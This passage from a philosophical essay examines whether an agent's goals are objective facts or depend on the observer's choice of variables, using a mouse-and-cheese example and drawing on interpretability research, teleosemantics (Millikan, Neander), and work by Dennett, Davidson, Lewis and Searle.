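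Richens and Everitt's theorem does recover such arrows, but in the variables that the experimenter changes. Suppose another experimenter describes the boxes by whether the lamp is on and whether the cheese "matches" it, that is, on the right when the lamp is on and on the left when the lamp is off. To make the cheese match, this experimenter has to look at the lamp first, so the change is not local in the original description. The two experimenters therefore test the agent with different sets of changes.

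*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the second theorem to agents that act partly at random or cannot see the full state, provided that δ is below one half. The extended theorem holds even when every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the experimenter still defines the goals in terms of the hidden states, so a competent agent has to know which bet is more likely to succeed. After placing its bet, the agent can do no better than move at random, and it may achieve the goal without noticing. If the experimenter defined the goals in terms of what the agent observes, an optimal agent would not need to know the hidden world. The variables in the recovered model therefore depend on how the experimenter defines the goals.

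What an agent observes depends on where the line is drawn between it and its environment, even though observations might seem to belong to an agent more clearly than any other variables. Active inference, a tradition in neuroscience that Levine describes, represents a goal as a probability distribution over the observations an agent would like to receive. An animal whose distribution is concentrated on a body temperature of 37°C finds cold surprising and acts to get warm. On this approach, a mouse wants the smell and taste of cheese, and a perfect imitation would satisfy it. But the mouse's observations differ depending on whether its eyes and nose count as part of the mouse or part of its environment.

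Levine also points to natural latents, a proposal by Wentworth and Lorell that might show that some variables do not depend on the observer. Roughly, a quantity is a natural latent if separate parts of the data each reveal it and those parts are independent of each other once it is known. The slipperiness of the ice meets both conditions. Any thousand trials on the icy grid are enough to estimate it closely, and once it is known, one batch of trials gives no further information about how often the mouse will slip in another. Under conditions like these, the hidden variables of two models that predict equally well must be translatable into each other.

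The mouse's policy qualifies in the same way, but its goal may not, because several goals can fit all the trials on a single grid. The records would have to come from many different grids before they could all reveal the same goal.

### Looking for the goal inside a network

Researchers can examine an artificial neural network much more easily than a mouse's brain. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* describes a network that moved a cartoon mouse sometimes towards the cheese and sometimes towards the corner. Eleven of its channels, or groups of units, tracked the position of the cheese. By changing the activity in these channels, the researchers could partly steer the mouse to other squares. This is better evidence than a correlation, because it shows that the channels helped determine where the mouse went. But to recognise what the channels stood for, the researchers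 had to compare them with the position of the cheese, which is outside the network.

Finding a network's own variables also requires deciding what counts as one. The obvious candidates are its neurons, the individual numbers that each layer computes. Networks typically apply a fixed function to each neuron separately, which gives neurons a role that arbitrary mixtures of them lack. But according to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by assigning each concept a direction, or pattern of activity across many neurons. These directions overlap slightly. In Levine's example, two neurons represent five concepts, whose directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon. If two neighbouring concepts are both active at strength 1, reading off either one gives 1.31 because the other interferes.

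To find such directions, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to describe each pattern of activity as a combination of a few directions. Levine asks whether this recovers the concepts a network uses or imposes a convenient new set of variables. If every pattern combines only a few concepts, and these combinations are varied enough, the directions are provably unique apart from their labels and scale. Real networks do not meet these conditions because some concepts often occur together. If a network is only ever shown yellow cheese, for example, the method may merge "yellow" and "cheese" into one direction. An observer watching a mouse that has only ever seen yellow cheese cannot separate the two either. The usual summary scores for these methods are also a poor guide to whether a direction reflects something the network learned, because even an untrained network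 can preserve structure in the input data, and that structure may be enough to produce a direction.

Even if researchers agreed on a network's internal variables, they would still need to know which ones guide its behaviour. Levine cites work by Arditi and colleagues on several chat models, in which a single direction predicted whether a model would refuse a request, and adding or subtracting that direction turned refusal on or off. The direction was therefore more than a variable the observers imposed on the models. But refusal is a behaviour, and finding what controls it doesn't show what outcome, if any, it is meant to achieve.

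Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to recognise goal-directedness in general. They generated 10,000 environments, each with ten states and four actions. For half of them they calculated the best policy for a randomly chosen reward, and for the other half they picked a policy at random. They then trained a classifier to tell the two kinds of policy apart. The most useful clue was whether a policy stayed in the same state, which random policies did more often. The next most useful was how many other states it could reach. These clues suggest that a policy pursues some reward, but they don't identify which one.

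Xu and Rivera applied a similar idea to Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta. They trained some copies on every word fragment in the solutions to a set of maths problems, and others on only one fragment per solution. They considered the second kind of training closer to what produces goal-directed behaviour, since an agent with rare rewards has to plan ahead. A classifier that had learned to distinguish the copies by their internal activity then correctly ranked models trained on one, ten or all fragments per solution from a different set of maths problems. However, all these models had learned to produce much the same kind of text, so the classifier was detecting how they had learned rather than what their goals were.

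Rajcic and Søgaard tried to read the goal itself from a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks that involved sorting points into two groups. They then used a separate classifier to predict from each network's weights which task it had learned. Linear and non-linear classifiers both did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that this might be due to the kind of classifier, but they argue that the deeper reason is that a goal can be multiply realisable, which means that different internal arrangements can implement it, so it leaves no single signature in the weights.

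A network can contain information about its task even if its raw weights are hard to read. For example, suppose one two-layer network multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3, and another multiplies by 1 and then by 6. Their weights differ, but combining the layers shows that both multiply by 6. In larger networks, swapping two hidden neurons along with their connections also changes the list of weights without changing what the network does. A classifier that reads the list in a fixed order has to learn to ignore these differences. An observer could instead run each network on points from both tasks and see which task's points it sorts correctly.

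If a network sorts both sets of points correctly, the task it was for may be evident only from its training, not from how it works. Even a successful classifier would have identified a task rather than a goal in the sense that the mouse has one, because these networks sort points and never act to bring anything about. The experiment is a good reason to be wary of reading goals from raw weights, but it provides little evidence about whether researchers could find goals in a trained agent by examining its activity and intervening on it.

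MacDermott and colleagues hope that researchers will eventually be able to reverse-engineer a network to find out which variables it is directed at. In the meantime, they plan to calculate MEG, their score for how well a goal predicts behaviour, using utility functions of a network's hidden states. They would have to restrict which hidden states these functions can use. The states just before the output largely determine the action, so a utility function that depended on them could predict almost any behaviour.

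Rajcic and Søgaard give another reason why examining an agent's internals may not be enough to settle its goal. They imagine a mouse that has learned to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. Its internal variable is "yellow", yet they think it is reasonable to say the mouse is searching for cheese, because part of what defines a goal lies outside the animal. They also cite El-Gaby and colleagues, who found neurons in mice that track the animal's progress through a task. A mouse could use such a variable to reach many different outcomes without representing any of them.

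### What the frog is after

Many philosophers look to a mouse's history to explain what makes cheese its goal when its brain registers only yellow things. Their standard example is a frog, which snaps its tongue at small dark things that move past it. In a pond these are usually flies, but the frog also snaps at a lead pellet flicked past it and ignores a fly that keeps still.

History-based accounts define a part's function as whatever it did in the past that explains why it is there now. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but they spread because they pumped blood, so pumping is their function. When a frog sees a small dark moving thing, its visual system produces a signal, and the signal makes the frog snap at it. Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander and Fred Dretske all used functions to explain what such signals are about, but they reached different conclusions.

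Millikan looks at the parts of the frog that use the signal. Snapping and swallowing helped the frog's ancestors only when something nutritious was in front of them. On her account, the signal therefore means "frog food here", and a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake.

Neander looks at the part that produces the signal, whose job is to respond to small dark moving things. It does that job correctly when a pellet goes past. Nothing in the frog's eye can respond to nutrition as such, and physiologists explain the frog's vision by the shapes and movements that excite its cells. On Neander's account, the signal therefore means "small dark moving thing", and the frog's visual system makes no error when it responds to a pellet, though the frog is unlucky to get one.

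Dretske thought that a signal's meaning depends on what it has the function of indicating, but he doubted that evolution could give an individual animal its reasons for acting. Natural selection explains why there are frogs with this wiring, but not why the signal makes this particular frog snap, since the frog would have been wired that way whatever happened in its life. For Dretske, an animal acts for a reason only when its own learning has shaped the behaviour, and its goal is then the kind of result that rewarded the behaviour. A mouse that has learned to press a lever for a chocolate drink can have the drink as its goal, but a frog's inborn snap has no goal of this kind.

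The disagreement between Millikan and Neander is partly about which question to ask. The frog's visual system could have the function of detecting small dark moving things while its snapping has the function of getting food. An observer needs the first description to predict what the frog will snap at and the second to judge whether the snap succeeded.

Jerry Fodor objected that natural selection cannot distinguish between the two descriptions. In the frog's past, nearly everything small, dark and moving was food, so frogs that snapped at small, dark, moving things also caught food. A distinction from Elliott Sober helps here. He describes a toy in which balls fall through sieves with smaller and smaller holes. The smallest balls are all green, so only green balls reach the bottom. They get there because they are small, and if someone painted them red, red balls would reach the bottom instead.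 In Sober's terms, there is selection *of* green balls but selection *for* smallness.

The same test shows that nutrition mattered to the frog's ancestors. If the small dark things in their pond had been pellets, the frogs would have starved. But darkness and movement also mattered, because a pale or motionless fly would not have triggered a snap. All of these were causes in one chain that runs from a moving speck to a signal, a snap, a full stomach and finally offspring. We can learn from the history what each link contributed, but a philosopher still has to say which link is the goal. Few people would choose the last link and say that the frog snaps because it wants offspring. Observers of the hungry mouse face the same choice between its position, the cheese and the end of its hunger.

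A system's history can also point to a goal that doesn't help predict its behaviour. Suppose a breeder always puts cheese on the right and, for many generations, breeds only from mice that get it. The descendants run to the right from birth. The breeder selected for getting cheese, since moving the cheese would have changed which mice had offspring. But if the breeder now moves the cheese to the left, the mice still run right, much as the network trained on CoinRun ran past the coin. On a history-based account, the mice are failing at their goal of getting cheese, but saying that they go right better predicts what they will do next.

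Systems without a history pose a further difficulty. Suppose lightning strikes a swamp and happens to produce an exact physical copy of a frog. (In Donald Davidson's original case, the lightning copies a person.) The copy would snap at flies, and every experiment on it would give the same result as on the original. But on Millikan's and Neander's accounts, its snapping has no function and food is not its goal, because it has no ancestors that were selected for anything. Both accepted this kind of consequence, on the ground that a theory of function should explain actual organisms and can give odd answers about impossible ones. On their accounts, then, two systems can differ in their goals even though no intervention on either would reveal the difference.

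### Goals that keep a system going

The copied frog would still starve without food, which suggests its present needs might determine its goals. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) develop an idea of this kind in *Defining Agency*, and Abel and colleagues draw on their definition in arguing that agency depends on a frame. *Defining Agency* sets three conditions for being an agent. The system must define its own boundary, so that an observer does not have to draw it. It must be a source of activity rather than something its surroundings merely push around. And it must regulate this activity according to norms, which means things can go well or badly for the system itself.

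In their account, norms come from the system's need to maintain itself. A bacterium continually rebuilds its membrane and the molecules that do the rebuilding, and it would soon cease to exist if it stopped. When it swims towards sugar, it changes its relation to its surroundings in a way that helps to keep this process going. Sugar is therefore good for the bacterium whether or not anyone is observing it, and whatever happened to its ancestors.

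This proposal favours the variables on which the system's continued existence depends. For a mouse on the icy grid, energy matters more than cheese, and cheese matters more than position. If an experimenter swaps the cheese for filler with no nutrients, a mouse that keeps eating it is doing badly by its own standard, even if it seems satisfied.

But a need is different from a goal. Bacteria also swim towards some chemicals that they can't use as food. On the self-maintenance account, such a bacterium has gone wrong, although its movements look the same as when it swims towards sugar. As with the frog, we can use the account to judge when behaviour serves the system, but an observer has to know which chemicals the bacterium detects to predict what it will do.

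The account also implies that many systems people commonly describe as having goals have none. A thermostat regulates a room's temperature, but it does not build or repair itself, and keeping the room warm does not help it continue to exist. Winning or losing does not affect whether a chess program continues to run. The same is true of the trained networks in the maze and coin games, and of most language models. The table compares this account with those based on history.

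| System | Goal based on history? | Goal based on self-maintenance? |
|---|---|---|
| bacterium | yes | yes |
| frog | yes | yes |
| copy of a frog produced by lightning | no | yes |
| thermostat | yes, from its designers | no |
| trained game-playing network | yes, if training counts as selection | no |
| candle flame | no | no |

The candle flame shows why the third condition matters. A flame helps to keep itself burning by melting wax and drawing in air, but it does nothing to find more fuel when its supply runs low. A robot that looks for a charger when its battery is low comes closer. It regulates its behaviour in a way that keeps it running, but it does not produce its own parts, so it would not qualify as an agent unless someone relaxed the definition. Barandiaran and colleagues do not restrict agency to living things, and an artificial system that maintained itself could qualify.

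Someone who accepts the account could reply that chess programs have goals only in a borrowed sense, because people built them and care about who wins. That may be right about what matters to the program itself. It is less helpful for AI safety, because a program that competently pursues an unintended outcome can do harm even if its survival doesn't depend on whether it succeeds.

Some living things also act in ways that end their own lives. A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies, and Pacific salmon die after spawning. A person on hunger strike refuses food for the sake of something else. One response is to apply the account to the bee's colony, which also maintains itself and could have norms that the sting serves. An observer then has to decide whether the bee or the colony is the agent. The hunger striker is harder to explain. Barandiaran and Di Paolo later extended the idea to habits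 and ways of life, which also sustain themselves by shaping what a person does next. On this view, a political commitment could have norms that conflict with the body's, and the body's needs would no longer settle what the person is trying to achieve.

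## Whether goals are facts or interpretations

Facts about a mouse's brain, ancestry and bodily needs sometimes support different descriptions of its goal. Philosophers disagree about whether any further fact determines which description is correct. Some think a goal is a state inside the system that exists whether or not anyone finds it. Others think a system has a goal if the best interpretation of its behaviour gives it one, and that there may be more than one best interpretation.

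### The intentional stance

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, an observer uses the thing's physical make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, the observer assumes that it will work as its designers intended. For example, someone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, the observer attributes to the thing the beliefs and desires that a rational agent ought to have in its situation, usually including desires for survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and predicts that it will act on them.

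On Dennett's account, having beliefs and desires just means being a system whose behaviour can be reliably predicted by attributing beliefs and desires to it. He excludes cases where the attribution predicts nothing that observers did not already know. Otherwise the account might include everything, even a lectern, which stays where it is just as it would if it believed that it stood at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to remain there.

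This reply seems to make goals depend on what an observer happens to know, since an engineer who understands a thermostat can predict it without mentioning desires. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians who could predict humans in the same way, particle by particle, which raises the question of whether humans would have beliefs or desires from the Martians' point of view. Dennett answers with the example of a stockbroker who orders 500 shares of General Motors. The Martians predict every movement of the broker's fingers and vocal cords, but they miss a real pattern unless they see that countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. Observers can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it would work is an objective fact.

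MacDermott and colleagues' score, MEG, depends on which goal and variables an observer chooses to test, but everyone who makes the same choices gets the same number.

Dennett also explains how a system's goal comes to concern one quantity and not another. A thermostat has no concept of heat. If someone connected the same mechanism to different equipment, it would regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. By itself, the mechanism only keeps some quantity near a set level, and its connection to a room makes that quantity temperature. If engineers also let it see people shivering, work out from a map that it is probably somewhere cold, and buy its own fuel, each addition would leave fewer quantities that could be substituted for temperature. Dennett thinks almost no substitution of this kind is possible in practice for a human being.

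On this view, the more complex a system is, the less choice there is about which variables describe its goal. But a complex system's extra connections do not always settle which of two links in the same causal chain its goal is about. For example, a mouse has rich connections to cheese, through sight, smell and memory, and also to its own hunger, so these connections may not settle whether its goal is to get cheese or to relieve hunger.

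### Two interpreters who both predict well

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a bit-by-bit list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. His examples include pictures made of 900 dots that form black and white stripes, with some dots changed at random. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, but if few enough dots are changed, sending "stripes" and a list of exceptions takes fewer. The same data written in another number system would look like noise to most people, but the pattern would still be there. Recoding a mouse's movements can likewise hide a goal from an observer without removing it, as long as the record also includes where the cheese is.

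Two people can also find different real patterns in the same data. Dennett imagines Brown and Jones, whose interpretations of a woman called Ella agree about most of her beliefs and desires but sometimes lead to different predictions, such as whether she will order steak or lobster. Each treats their own wrong predictions as noise. Each is right in some of the cases where they disagree, but neither can learn from those cases how to improve. Dennett holds that there may then be no deeper fact about which interpretation gives Ella's real beliefs and desires, even if Brown and Jones disagree about a momentous decision.

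A mouse can produce a similar tie. Suppose one observer thinks it wants cheese and another thinks it wants to be in the right-hand square.

| Number of trials | Cheese | Mouse goes | "Wants cheese" | "Wants the right-hand square" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | right | right | correct | correct |
| 8 | right | left | wrong | wrong |
| 10 | left | left | correct | wrong |
| 10 | left | right | wrong | correct |

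Each observer is right in 82 trials out of 100, and would win $64 by betting a dollar on every trial at even odds. But a third observer could say that the mouse wants both things equally. The mouse would usually go right when the cheese is on the right, and go either way when the cheese is on the left. If this observer predicts "right" with probability 0.9 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, the whole record is about 1,400 times as probable under these predictions as under those of either other observer, who each allow for 18% errors.

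Dennett accepts that many ties end like this but denies that all must. A tie would be permanent only if no third interpretation predicted well enough to justify any extra complexity. He argues that this could happen but gives no actual case. Even if he is right, that would not make goals relative to variables, because Brown and Jones have the same records and describe Ella in the same terms. They disagree about which parts of her behaviour are pattern and which are noise.

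*Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposes a more strongly realist test. The test measures how hard it is to interpret a physical system as having a given pattern, and it requires that a short program can compute the interpretation. An interpretation of Ella that needed a new excuse for every surprising action would do badly on this test.

### Temperature scales

Donald Davidson also thought that different interpretations could fit a person equally well, but he found this much less troubling. He built on the work of his teacher W. V. O. Quine, who argued that no translation of a language is uniquely correct. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, Davidson's theory also allows rival interpretations of a speaker with no objective way to choose between them. In a passage that Dennett quotes, Davidson compares these interpretations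 to temperature scales. The air can be at 32 degrees Fahrenheit and 0 degrees Celsius without contradiction, and nobody concludes that temperature is unreal.

Davidson gives a similar example about preferences. If the numbers 1, 2 and 3 correctly represent how much someone values three options, then so do −17, −2 and 13. Multiplying each number in the first list by 15 and subtracting 32 gives the second. The middle option is halfway between the others on both lists, so both predict the same choices, including choices between gambles. Amin and Singh dismissed this ambiguity in reward functions as harmless, and MEG is the same for both lists.

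Interpretations that differ only as two temperature scales do show only relativity of description. The comparison also fits the two codings of a mouse's movements, provided that the observers know where the cheese is and can translate between them. It does not fit "wants cheese" and "wants its hunger to end", because these lead to different predictions about what the mouse will do when someone replaces the cheese with filler. Dennett similarly objects that switching temperature scales never changes the prediction of whether water will freeze, while Brown and Jones disagree about what Ella will do.

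*Measuring the Mental* weighs the arguments for and against Davidson's comparison and concludes that indeterminacy of meaning depends largely on indeterminacy about what is rational. Armstrong and Mindermann reached a similar conclusion about goals.

### The best interpretation

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his history and what he would have done in other circumstances. Lewis asks how these facts determine what Karl believes, what he desires and what his words mean. He wants to know what makes an interpretation correct, not how anyone could find out.

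He proposes six constraints. Four concern language, so only two apply to a mouse. Under the principle of charity, Karl should have roughly the beliefs and desires that we would have had with his evidence and training. Under the rationalization principle, those beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. More precisely, no other action available to him at the time should have higher expected utility.

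The rationalization principle rules out Armstrong and Mindermann's example of a mouse that hates cheese but always acts against its own goals. Lewis takes the principle from the common-sense theory that gives words like "desire" their meaning, which is a reply to the objection that it is just another assumption. If a state reliably leads an animal to cheese, it is hard to see why anyone would call it a hatred of cheese.

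Charity is harder to apply to a mouse, because it relies on our own opinion of what is worth wanting. Lewis accepts this and asks whether we should instead use an opinion we do not hold. He also allows Karl's desires to differ from ours, since Karl may have learned to like raw eel. But mice and people did not start with the same basic values, so an observer would need a version of the principle suited to mice.

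Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, says that an interpretation should fit Karl's whole kind, not just Karl. He compares Karl to a mass-produced calculator. In every normal calculator of that model, a certain internal state means that a certain number is in memory. A faulty calculator in that state has the same number in memory, even if the fault stops the state from having its usual effects. By this reasoning, a brain-damaged mouse might want cheese and still run away from it, because it is in the state that normally sends mice towards cheese. An observer would have to decide whether the mouse's kind is all mice, a laboratory strain or mice with similar training. Lewis admits that this choice may leave some attitudes indeterminate.

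Lewis also accepts that there may be no single answer when no interpretation satisfies all the constraints and several compromises are equally good. His example is a compulsive thief with confused desires. But he refuses to believe that two different interpretations of someone's beliefs and desires could both satisfy the constraints perfectly. If anyone proved that they could, he would conclude that we had not yet found all the constraints. He calls this a credo and does not argue for it.

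On this account, the choice of variables limits what an observer knows, but it does not determine what the mouse wants. The physical facts include how the mouse would respond to filler, even if the observer has no variable for hunger. Lewis leaves one choice open when he tells us to compare a "suitable" set of possible actions. Recording which paw the mouse moves first can raise its MEG score, but it makes no difference to Lewis's principle, because both ways of going right are still among the best options.

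### Inner causes and minds

Realists such as Jerry Fodor, whose view Dennett calls "industrial-strength Realism", expect to find beliefs and desires inside the head. According to Fodor, the brain contains something like sentences in a language of thought, and these produce the pattern that people see in one another's behaviour, with some noise from mistakes and distractions. If Fodor is right, looking inside Ella's brain could show whether Brown or Jones is correct, even if both predict her behaviour well.

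In *True Believers*, Dennett gives what he considers the best reason for expecting such structures. As a system learns to recognise more words and respond in more ways, the complexity it needs tends to grow enormously. Brains somehow avoid this problem, and a language is the only model we have of something finite that can represent an almost unlimited range of things. He thinks the hypothesis is worth pursuing but not certain. The success of the intentional stance shows a pattern in behaviour, but researchers still have to find out whether the brain has a matching one.

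Goals can be causes even without such inner sentences. In Dennett's example, a restaurant's English sign offering a free lunch would draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and changing the typeface would matter less than changing what people took the sign to mean. What people believe therefore affects what they do, and an experimenter can test this without knowing how their brains store the belief.

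John Searle's answer depends on the kind of system. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, he calls a feature intrinsic if it exists independently of any observer, and observer-relative if it exists only relative to observers or users. He argues in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* that computation is observer-relative, because a voltage's physical properties don't make it a 0 or a 1 unless someone interprets it that way. On the usual definition of computation, he says, the wall behind him is running the word processor WordStar, since some pattern in its molecules has the same structure as the program. A stricter definition might exclude the wall, but Searle thinks computation would still depend on someone's interpretation.

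A similar distinction applies to goals. *Searle: Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, a set of notes on one of Searle's articles, gives the example of a chess program that "wants" to take a bishop. The program's desire is probably only derivative, meaning that it depends on the programmer's, whereas a person's desire to take the bishop is original. On this view, a mouse with a mind can really want cheese, whichever variables anyone uses to describe it, while a thermostat has a goal only when someone interprets it as having one.

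The argument about the wall does not by itself establish this. Searle contrasts computers with carburettors and thermostats, which people define by their physical effects, and remarks that nobody claims they could make a carburettor out of pigeons. Kenton and colleagues define goals similarly, by how a system's behaviour changes when its actions lead to different results. An observer cannot give a wall a goal of this kind just by interpreting it differently. Searle could reply that a chess program with such a goal still does not really want anything. That disagreement would be about whether wanting requires a mind, and choosing other variables would not settle it.

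### The four premises of frame-dependence

Abel and colleagues argue that even whether a system is an agent depends on a reference frame. They start from four conditions, based on Barandiaran and colleagues' definition of agency: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to that goal. For each condition, they argue that an observer has to commit to something before deciding whether a system meets it.

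They illustrate the boundary between an agent and its surroundings with an example from Niels Bohr. A stick in a person's hand could count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. Jiang's learning programs are another example, since their image processing can fall on either side of the boundary.

The second condition distinguishes a bird flapping its wings from a wall falling over when a wrecking ball hits it, because the energy for the wall's fall comes from the ball and its operator. An observer needs a causal model to decide such cases in general. Kenton and colleagues had already said that finding an agent in a model depends on the model's variables.

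The third condition is difficult because anything can seem to have a goal. Abel and colleagues suggest that a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A reward of zero is consistent with any behaviour. An observer therefore needs a principle to separate meaningful goals from meaningless ones, such as a preference for simplicity or Dennett's question of whether assuming a goal is useful.

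Whether a policy is adaptive depends on what counts as a change. A fixed policy always gives the same action for the same input, but it can give a different action for each input. It is therefore adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change.

An agent has to meet all the conditions, so Abel and colleagues conclude that any judgement about agency depends on all four commitments, which together make up the frame. They call these commitments arbitrary. They present the argument as purely philosophical, and leave a mathematical definition of frames and a formal proof to future work.

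Their frame includes more than a set of variables, and the variables matter mainly for the condition about the source of action. Two observers could use the same variables and still disagree about whether a fixed policy is adaptive. The argument is also about whether a system is an agent, not which goal it has, so it would not show that what a mouse wants depends on the variables chosen to describe it.

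### From a necessary choice to an arbitrary one

Most of these premises establish only that more than one choice is plausible, not that the choice is arbitrary. A doctor checking a patient for a fever can plausibly put the thermometer in the mouth or the ear. The two readings may differ slightly, but there are good reasons to rule out many other places.

Some of the choices also just specify the question. A person and a person with a stick are two different systems, so there is no conflict if only one can reach a high shelf. Abel and colleagues anticipate this objection to the boundary condition and reply that their argument does not rest on that condition alone. But the same objection applies to adaptivity. Everyone can agree that a fixed policy's actions vary with its inputs and that its rule stays the same. They disagree only about which of these facts to call adaptation, so what is relative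 is the description.

The premise about the source of action supports the claim that evidence for an agent depends on the variables chosen, because someone using a model with more variables can describe experiments that reveal an agent missing from the smaller model.

The premise about goals is the strongest, because the data do not determine which principle to use. But some principles are better than others. The rock would do nothing different if people became harder to convince, so it fails any test that requires a system to respond to the effects of its behaviour. One could call this requirement arbitrary too, but Lewis would probably say that it is part of what people mean by acting for a goal.

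Even if all four premises were true, some verdicts might be the same in every frame. For example, a system that fails one condition in every reasonable frame is never an agent. Abel and colleagues state their conclusion for any system, but their premises cover only "nearly all" systems, "many" systems or particular cases.

They also say that it is unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible, and suggest that predictive or explanatory power might be one. If such a principle were defensible, the choice of frame would not be arbitrary. They have shown that judgements about agency require choices, some of which have no single correct answer. That gives some support to relativity of fact in borderline cases such as the thermostat, but not for every system.

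### A gas that seems to want to shrink

Samengo (2017) reaches a similar conclusion from physics in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*. A goal-directed system can start in many different states and end in one of a few, as when a football starts anywhere on the pitch and ends up in the goal. The system's entropy, here the amount of information needed to specify its state, therefore falls. Samengo also argues the converse, that an observer can attribute a goal to any system whose entropy falls.

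But the laws of physics are reversible, so information about the starting state cannot disappear. It has to move to something the observer is not tracking. Samengo illustrates this with Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that controls a door between two chambers of gas and lets molecules pass only from right to left. Suppose there are 100 molecules and we record only which chamber each is in. This takes 100 bits at first. At the end every molecule is on the left, and the demon's memory contains the information about where they started.

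| System | Bits at the start | Bits at the end |
|---|---|---|
| gas | 100 | 0 |
| demon's memory | 0 | 100 |
| gas and memory together | 100 | 100 |

An observer who tracks only the gas can say that the gas's goal is to shrink into the left-hand chamber. If the observer includes the demon, the total entropy stays the same and this goal disappears. Samengo concludes that observers create agents by choosing where to draw the boundaries, and that agents do not exist in themselves.

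That conclusion does not follow from the table. The rows are all true at once, and everyone who draws the same boundary gets the same numbers. The observer decides which system to describe, but does not make the entropy of the gas fall. Samengo partly agrees, saying that "merits are shared" between observers and the world. Observers also have reasons to prefer some descriptions. For example, someone who believed that the gas wanted to shrink would make bad predictions whenever the demon stopped working.

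The definition also makes goals very easy to find. A marble in a bowl ends up at the bottom wherever it starts, because friction passes its energy to the surroundings, so by this definition it has the goal of reaching the bottom. But if someone turned the bowl upside down, the marble would roll off without trying to get back. Much of the observer's freedom in Samengo's argument comes from this low standard for goals.

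### Measuring goals objectively

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that neither of the usual ways of looking for goals can measure them objectively. Some researchers follow Dennett and score a goal by how well it predicts behaviour. Dennett allows several interpretations to be valid at once if each predicts well, so the score measures only how well someone's model fits the system. Other researchers look for goals inside a system and assume there is something definite there to find. Rajcic and Søgaard call this assumption essentialism and reject it, partly because very different internal arrangements can serve the same goal.

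However, the fit between a system and a model can be an objective fact. A thermometer reading depends on the thermometer as well as the room, but it still carries information about the room. Dennett rejects the suggestion that having beliefs is "in the eye of the beholder", and Rajcic and Søgaard use almost the same phrase in their title. To establish relativity of fact, they would also have to show that there is nothing to a goal beyond such fits and that rival interpretations can permanently fit equally well. Otherwise, their argument supports only relativity of evidence.

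They also ask whether a mouse wants cheese if it wants it only with olives, and whether legal ownership of the cheese would satisfy it. An experimenter could answer the question about olives by offering the mouse cheese, olives, and both together. People who saw the results might still disagree about whether to call this "wanting cheese", but they would agree about what the mouse will eat.

Rajcic and Søgaard discuss several alternatives to their position. Many researchers still believe that agents contain identifiable goals. These researchers might accept that goals are elusive in theory but say that the measures are useful in practice. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to this, as long as researchers state their assumptions and use the measures only where appropriate. Others might share Rajcic and Søgaard's doubts but prefer a different solution, or think there is none.

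Their own solution is to put many agents in realistic simulations and watch for features such as persistence and sensitivity to norms, without deciding in advance what the agents want. They acknowledge that people's use of AI agents keeps changing, so a simulation may soon be out of date. The experimenter must also still choose variables, because recording that a system persists requires saying what it keeps trying to do. For example, a mouse may keep returning to the cheese without returning to the same square.

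In support, Rajcic and Søgaard cite Jonathan Hill and colleagues, who argue that goal-directedness is a phenomenon in its own right, whether or not it is useful for explaining anything. Hill and colleagues warn that anyone who confuses the phenomenon with its supposed explanation will also confuse describing behaviour with explaining it. They think goal-directed behaviour comes from "normative patterns of action" rather than particular goals.

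If Hill and colleagues are right, it could be an objective fact that a mouse is goal-directed even if there is no definite answer about whether its goal is cheese or relief from hunger. That fits poorly with the idea that goal-directedness depends on the observer's interpretation. Rajcic and Søgaard can still say that existing measures do not capture goal-directedness, but this does not show that an objective measure is impossible.

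### The comparison with velocity

The term "reference frame" comes from physics, where a quantity can be relative to a frame without being a matter of opinion. If a train is moving at 30 metres per second and a passenger walks forward through it, the passenger's speed might be 1 metre per second relative to the train and 31 relative to the platform. An observer on the train or the platform can work out the other's figure by adding or subtracting the train's speed. What would be the corresponding rule for goals?

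If two variable sets contain the same information, an observer can simply rewrite the utility function, as with the two codings of the mouse's movements. If one set leaves something out, the averaging step in MacDermott and colleagues' proof sometimes provides a rule. Take a mouse on the icy grid that values cheese at 1 and no cheese at 0, and let *q* be the probability that the cheese is on the right. An observer who records only its choice and position can describe the same preferences with

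*U*(right) = *q* and *U*(left) = 1 − *q*.

When *q* is 0.9, the mouse seems to prefer the right-hand square. If someone moves the cheese so that *q* is 0.1, the mouse seems to prefer the left-hand one. Similarly, the passenger's speed relative to the platform changes when the train slows down, even if the passenger keeps walking at the same pace.

But this rule works in only one direction. Someone who knows that the mouse wants cheese, and how often the cheese is on each side, can work out what the other observer will see. Knowing only that the mouse values the two squares at 0.9 and 0.1 isn't enough to work out that it wants cheese, because a mouse that simply liked the right-hand square could have the same preferences. Physicists can treat all steadily moving frames as equals because each can be converted into any other, which isn't true of variable sets of different sizes.

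A shadow may be a better comparison. Its shape depends on where the lamp is, and someone who knows the object's shape can predict the shadow it will cast from any lamp position. Objects of many shapes could usually cast the same shadow, but that doesn't mean the object has no shape of its own.

The actor-critic program is a harder case. Someone with the detailed model can predict that, once the critic has relearned, the program will choose whatever brings reward. They can therefore explain why an observer with the coarse model finds a single agent that seeks reward, but neither of the two agents in the detailed model has that goal. The rule converts one observer's predictions into the other's without showing which of them has found the program's real goal.

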